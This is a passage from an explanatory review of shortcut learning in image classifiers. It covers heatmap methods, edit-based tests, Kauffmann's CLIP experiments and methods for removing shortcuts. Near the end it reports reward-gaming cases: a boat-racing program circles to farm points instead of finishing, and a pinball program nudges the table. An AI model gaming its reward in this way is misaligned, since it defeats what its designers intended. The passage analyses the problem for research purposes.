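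Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using these tests to rank methods. The group included all five people who wrote the first horse report. They showed that pure noise does very well on the weight test, because a method scores higher the less its heatmaps resemble each other, whatever the reason. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones unchanged, so anything the lower layers filter out should still get no relevance. In addition, the 2018 tests ignored the signs of the relevance scores, and Integrated Gradients passes the weight test only when signs are included.

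Binder and colleagues preferred to test a heatmap by blurring parts of the picture and checking whether the network's output changed most where the heatmap was strongest. LRP did well on this measure. Wilming and colleagues objected that such measures reward methods for highlighting suppressors. The two groups disagree partly about whether a heatmap should show what affects the output or which features carry information about the answer. Of Binder and colleagues' objections, only the one about signs applies to the 2026 study, which compared fully trained models.

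In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps help someone who does not know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays in which the images for one age group carried a hospital tag, and on photographs of dog breeds with similar artefacts. To find out whether a model relied on a tag, they added the tag to pictures that the model had assigned to other groups and counted how often its answer switched to the tagged group. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10%.

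They then compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog breeds, the simplest gradient method scored 0.71 on spurious models and 0.76 on normal ones, so its heatmaps highlighted the tag at least as strongly when the model did not rely on the tag. They did not test LRP.

They also asked 200 people whether a model was fit for use. People who weren't warned about spurious signals did not conclusively reject the models that relied on them, whichever kind of explanation they saw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a milder conclusion, that some methods may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations.

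The researchers studying the horse classifier used heatmaps to find a shortcut they hadn't known about, but they were experts in the method, and the heatmaps highlighted an area well away from the horse. A less visible cue would have been harder to find. The methods that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested did poorly on a blurred background even when those researchers knew it was there.

### Checking a heatmap with an edit

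A heatmap can suggest which of thousands of possible features to edit, and editing that feature then tests the suggestion, as Pfungst's trials did with Hans. The count that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used would work well for the horse classifier. Someone could add the tag to all 4,678 test pictures without a horse and count how many the classifier then labeled as horses.

Edits can also mislead, because an edited picture may look unlike anything in the training set, and a clumsy patch may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the feature. Adding a different line of text of the same size can serve as a control. The edit should also change the whole feature. In the suppressor example, setting only $x_2$ to zero moves the output from 2 to 7, which looks like reliance on a clue, but removing the disturbance from both inputs leaves the output unchanged.

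Some newer methods build the edits into the explanation. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests models that take both an image and text, and compares each result with the model's usual pattern, a baseline that a single heatmap lacks. Its method flagged every planted image shortcut and 74% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms, though on small sets of examples. *Hide and Seek* (2026) hides concepts in a picture to measure how much they matter to the model. As a planted shortcut became more common in training, the method correctly assigned less importance to the real concepts.

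## The case that shortcuts come from data and training, in neural networks too

The Fisher vector classifier was an old kind of model even in 2015, and the neural network in the same study hardly used the copyright tag. But the usual argument is that better models can still learn shortcuts because of how they are trained. Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on labelled examples, and any feature that predicts the label helps with that, whether or not it is part of the object.

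*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, is the classic statement of the argument. They argue that a model can learn a shortcut only if the data makes it available. The model's choice among the available rules then depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training method to favour some rules over others.

Models tend to rely on simple features over complex ones. Horses vary in colour, pose and size, and the rider may hide half the animal. The copyright tag has nearly the same lettering in nearly the same place every time, so a model can learn it from far fewer examples. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that the resulting rule is valid within the dataset. It becomes a mistake when somebody uses the classifier on pictures from elsewhere.

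Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a neural network to recognise smiles from 800 photographs of celebrities. Every photograph had a watermark in the lower right corner. The watermark was fairly opaque on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. A rule that uses only the watermark's opacity would score 98% on pictures like these, and 50% on a test set where opacity is unrelated to smiling.

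The network scored 94.0% on validation pictures that had the same bias but 51.3% on a balanced test set of 19,400, so it had learned almost nothing about smiles. Accuracy fell less when the misleading cue was harder to pick up. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender, the network averaged 72.7% across the four combinations of hair and gender.

These conditions were deliberately extreme. The network started from random weights, had few pictures to learn from, and could be right 98% of the time by using the watermark. The copyright tag was on only a fifth of the horse pictures, so a model that used only the tag would have missed most of the horses.

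### Whether the original network was immune

The Fisher vector classifier learned from the PASCAL VOC 2007 pictures. For the neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues started from one trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC 2012. Because both the model and the data differed, the comparison cannot show which of them kept the network from relying on the tag. The network may have ignored the tag because it already had good features for recognising animals, or because it had seen fewer tags.

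The same network had learned the aeroplane border shortcut, so it was not immune to shortcuts. Later researchers came closer to answering the separate question of whether a neural network would learn the copyright tag shortcut from the 2007 pictures.

Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, trained VGG16, a common neural network, on PASCAL VOC 2007. To make heatmaps that also showed how certain the explanation was, they randomly switched off parts of the trained network, made an LRP heatmap, and repeated this many times, typically 100. They then took the 5th percentile of each pixel's relevance. If that value is positive, the pixel counted towards "horse" in about 95% of the heatmaps.

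In a horse photograph with a tag in the bottom left corner, the tag had high relevance even at the 5th percentile. Bykov and colleagues took this to confirm that the network used the tag. They reported the tag again the following year in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021).

The percentile rules out highlights that appear for some versions of the network and not others, but not a bias in LRP that affects every version's heatmap. If LRP tends to highlight conspicuous print whatever a network has learned, it will do so in all 100 heatmaps, and the 5th percentile will still be high. The researchers did not report removing the tag to see whether the network's answer changed.

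In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found the tag with another kind of model, an anomaly detector. Such a model normally learns what ordinary examples look like and gives a high score to anything else. They used ImageNet pictures as the ordinary examples and the PASCAL VOC horses as the anomalies, so the detector should have highlighted horses. But on some pictures it gave its highest scores to the tag, and on others to bars, grids and fences.

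Their heatmaps are better evidence than most, because they are part of the detector's calculation. The network's last layer produces a small grid of numbers $\phi_{ij}$, each computed from one region of the picture, and the anomaly score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left(\sqrt{\phi_{ij}(x)^2+1}-1\right)$$

The heatmap is an enlarged version of the terms in this sum. A bright corner therefore added to the score, whereas an LRP heatmap depends on a choice of rules for dividing the score up afterwards. But the heatmap does not show whether the detector learned this from the tagged horses. Small print might also have scored highly after training on untagged horses, and the experiment did not include that comparison. Neither Bykov and colleagues nor Liznerski and colleagues reported an editing test.

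Together, these results make it likely that neural networks can learn to use the copyright tag from the 2007 pictures. Someone could test this by training a network on those pictures, removing the tags from the test pictures and counting how many horses it then misses.

### Larger collections and models without labels

Between 2019 and 2022, Christopher Anders and colleagues used SpRAy to look for artefacts in ImageNet's thousand categories and found that networks relied on several, including watermarks. So the problem was not limited to a benchmark of under 10,000 pictures. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, 2025) also reported shortcuts in four medical datasets, in two older types of network and in vision transformers, a newer design.

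Kauffmann and colleagues asked whether models that learn without labels have the same problem. This matters because people build many specialised programs on such models, and each program can inherit the problem. Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on the output of PubMedCLIP, the medical image model that matched X-rays partly by the text printed on them. All the positive scans came from a public collection on GitHub. The negative scans came partly from that collection and partly from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose scans were taken before the pandemic. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative scans, was 88.6%, with false alarms on 14% of the negative scans. On the GitHub scans alone, accuracy fell to 75.2% and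 the false alarm rate rose to 40%.

The test set had only 25 negative scans from GitHub, so 40% means about ten mistakes. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute them to the model's reliance on printed text. The mix of sources probably also contributed. In the training set, labeling every GitHub scan positive and every NIH scan negative would have been right for 94% of the scans. This resembles the horse case, where the tagged pictures came from one online repository.

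Their test on trucks is more direct. They tested how well three general image models trained without category labels, and an ordinary supervised network for comparison, could each distinguish eight kinds of truck. Heatmaps suggested that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, recognised garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. The researchers then added a logo to every test picture, so it no longer indicated any one kind of truck. In a second task, with 16 kinds of fish, the heatmaps highlighted people, so the researchers kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the categories.

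| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo test measured the effect of editing pictures across a whole test set, which the horse study did not do. The logo cannot have lowered CLIP's score simply by covering up the trucks, because the other three models lost less than one point. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, its score with the logos rose to 85.0%, and its score on the original pictures did not fall.

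The fish result is weaker evidence, because pictures with people in them may also be harder in other ways, and even the supervised network lost two points.

### How much the model contributes

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts arise less from the data than from the model and the way it learns. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and printed words and faces help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same picture. A person in the middle of the picture is likely to appear in both crops, so the models can match them well without learning much about the fish.

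CLIP also learned from different pictures, collected from the internet with their captions, so comparing it with the other models has the same weakness as the original horse comparison. A cleaner test in the same study changed one part of a model and kept the data fixed.

The model looks for defects in manufactured goods, such as bottles and pills. It compares a new picture $x$ with pictures $u$ of sound products, and gives a high score if even the nearest ones are far away. The distance is

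$$d(x,u) = \sum_i |x_i - u_i|^p$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels' values. The choice of $p$ determines how much small differences count. Suppose a defect changes 10 values by 1 each, while faint noise changes 1,000 values by 0.1 each. With $p = 1$, the defect contributes 10 and the noise 100. With $p = 2$, both contribute 10. With $p = 4$, the defect still contributes 10 but the noise only 0.1.

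Fine-grained noise mattered in practice. The researchers first shrank the pictures with a crude method that preserves it, then switched to one that smooths it away. With $p = 2$, the model missed 26% of defects after the switch, up from 4%, even though the pictures had improved. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.19 with $p = 1$, by 0.12 with $p = 2$ and by 0.08 with $p = 4$. The training pictures were the same throughout, so the differences between these falls came from the model. Blurring every picture before the model received it nearly eliminated the fall for $p = 2$.

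An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), also found that every detector it examined used wrong features in at least some cases, each in its own way. The horse classifier fits this pattern, since the pictures contained the tag and dividing each picture into fixed regions probably made the tag easier to use. Replacing the classifier with a newer model might therefore remove one shortcut and introduce another.

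### How well the known cures work

Anders and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts they found. One of their methods, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), works on the list of numbers that a network computes at some intermediate layer. It estimates the direction $v$ in which that list moves when an artefact is present, then gives every picture the amount of $v$ that is typical of pictures without the artefact. For a picture with list $a$, and an average $z$ over pictures without the artefact, the new list is

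$$a' = a - v\,(v \cdot a) + v\,(v \cdot z)$$

where $v$ has length 1. In an invented example, the first number measures evidence of a horse and the second evidence of a tag. If $a = (2, 5)$, $z = (1, 0.5)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, the result is $(2, 0.5)$. The tag is gone and the evidence of a horse remains. If the estimated direction is instead $(0.6, 0.8)$, the result is about $(-0.5, 1.6)$, and the method has destroyed the evidence of a horse while leaving some of the tag.

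Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight in training to the groups on which the model does worst.
- Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC) retrains the network with a penalty for responding to the direction $v$.
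- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each picture until the model changes its answer, and asks an expert whether the object itself has changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.

For the horse classifier, CFKD might produce an image of a car with a copyright tag, labelled as not a horse. In effect, CFKD tests the classifier on edited images and then trains it on the ones it gets wrong.

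The comparison used nine versions of five datasets, most with eight training pictures in each rare group. The scores below, for five of the nine versions, are test accuracies averaged over the groups. All the methods except CFKD had correct group labels.

| Task and misleading feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
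| Smiling, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine versions, but its worst-group accuracy on the watermark task was only 51.2%. On a second version of the cancer task, with a less even bias, it left the average at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, whereas DFR raised the average to 81.8%.

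CFKD's lead needs some qualification. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD. The experiments replaced the human expert with a second network trained on unbiased data, which few people with a biased dataset would have. DFR had to reuse the network's training pictures, although its inventors recommend new ones. The validation sets contained only two pictures from most rare groups, so choosing the best settings for any method was partly luck.

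The four other methods also depend on knowing which pictures contain the misleading feature. Delzer and Bender tried to identify those pictures with SpRAy. It worked almost perfectly on the squares, but for blond hair it gave no usable groups, and it often sorted the faces by background colour instead of gender. On the smiling task, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with an opaque watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's score on that task dropped from 68.7% to 57.0%. Automatic grouping rarely worked, so the researchers mostly drew the groups by hand on a plot.

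The copyright tag on the horse images was easier for SpRAy to find than the watermark on the faces. The tag was either present or absent, and it was not rare. The watermark was on every face in varying strength, and only ten faces in each class had the unusual strength. SpRAy's success with the tag is therefore weak evidence that it will find rare or gradual features, which people are also more likely to overlook.

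### Shortcuts and badly specified rewards

Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared the horse classifier to a well-known boat-racing program and described both as AI safety problems. The program received points for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to circle in one place and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race.

The two failures have different causes. The horse classifier's training labels were correct, and calling a sports car a horse is an error by those labels. But the classifier could label the training pictures correctly by recognising either horses or tags, and more varied pictures would have distinguished the two. The boat succeeded by its designers' standard, because circling earned more points. Practice on more courses with the same scoring would not have corrected its behaviour, so the designers had to change what earned points.

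The pinball program that nudged the table is more like the boat, because it exploited a loophole in the game and its score was genuine. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that it might do well only until someone updates the game to prevent excessive nudging.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) applies the story to a method for describing what happens inside a language model. One copy of the model turns an internal state into a few phrases of English, and another copy tries to reconstruct the state from those phrases. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld compare this accuracy to Hans's correct answers, because neither reveals how it was achieved.

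They give the example of a description with two parts: that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the state, so the second could be false without lowering the score much. Testing the second part would require changing the state and observing what the model does. The method's developers did this in some cases. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and altered the model's state to match, the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

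The comparison with Hans is fair as a warning about scores, but the fault Šekrst and Geld describe is more like the boat's than the horse classifier's. The training never rewarded truth, so a false description could allow accurate reconstruction on every text anyone tried.

Delzer and Bender also describe the horse study inaccurately. They write that the classifier identified horses "almost perfectly" because many of the pictures had a tag. It scored about 80%, and most of the horse pictures had no tag. They cite the case while discussing deep neural networks, but the classifier that relied on the tag was not a deep neural network.
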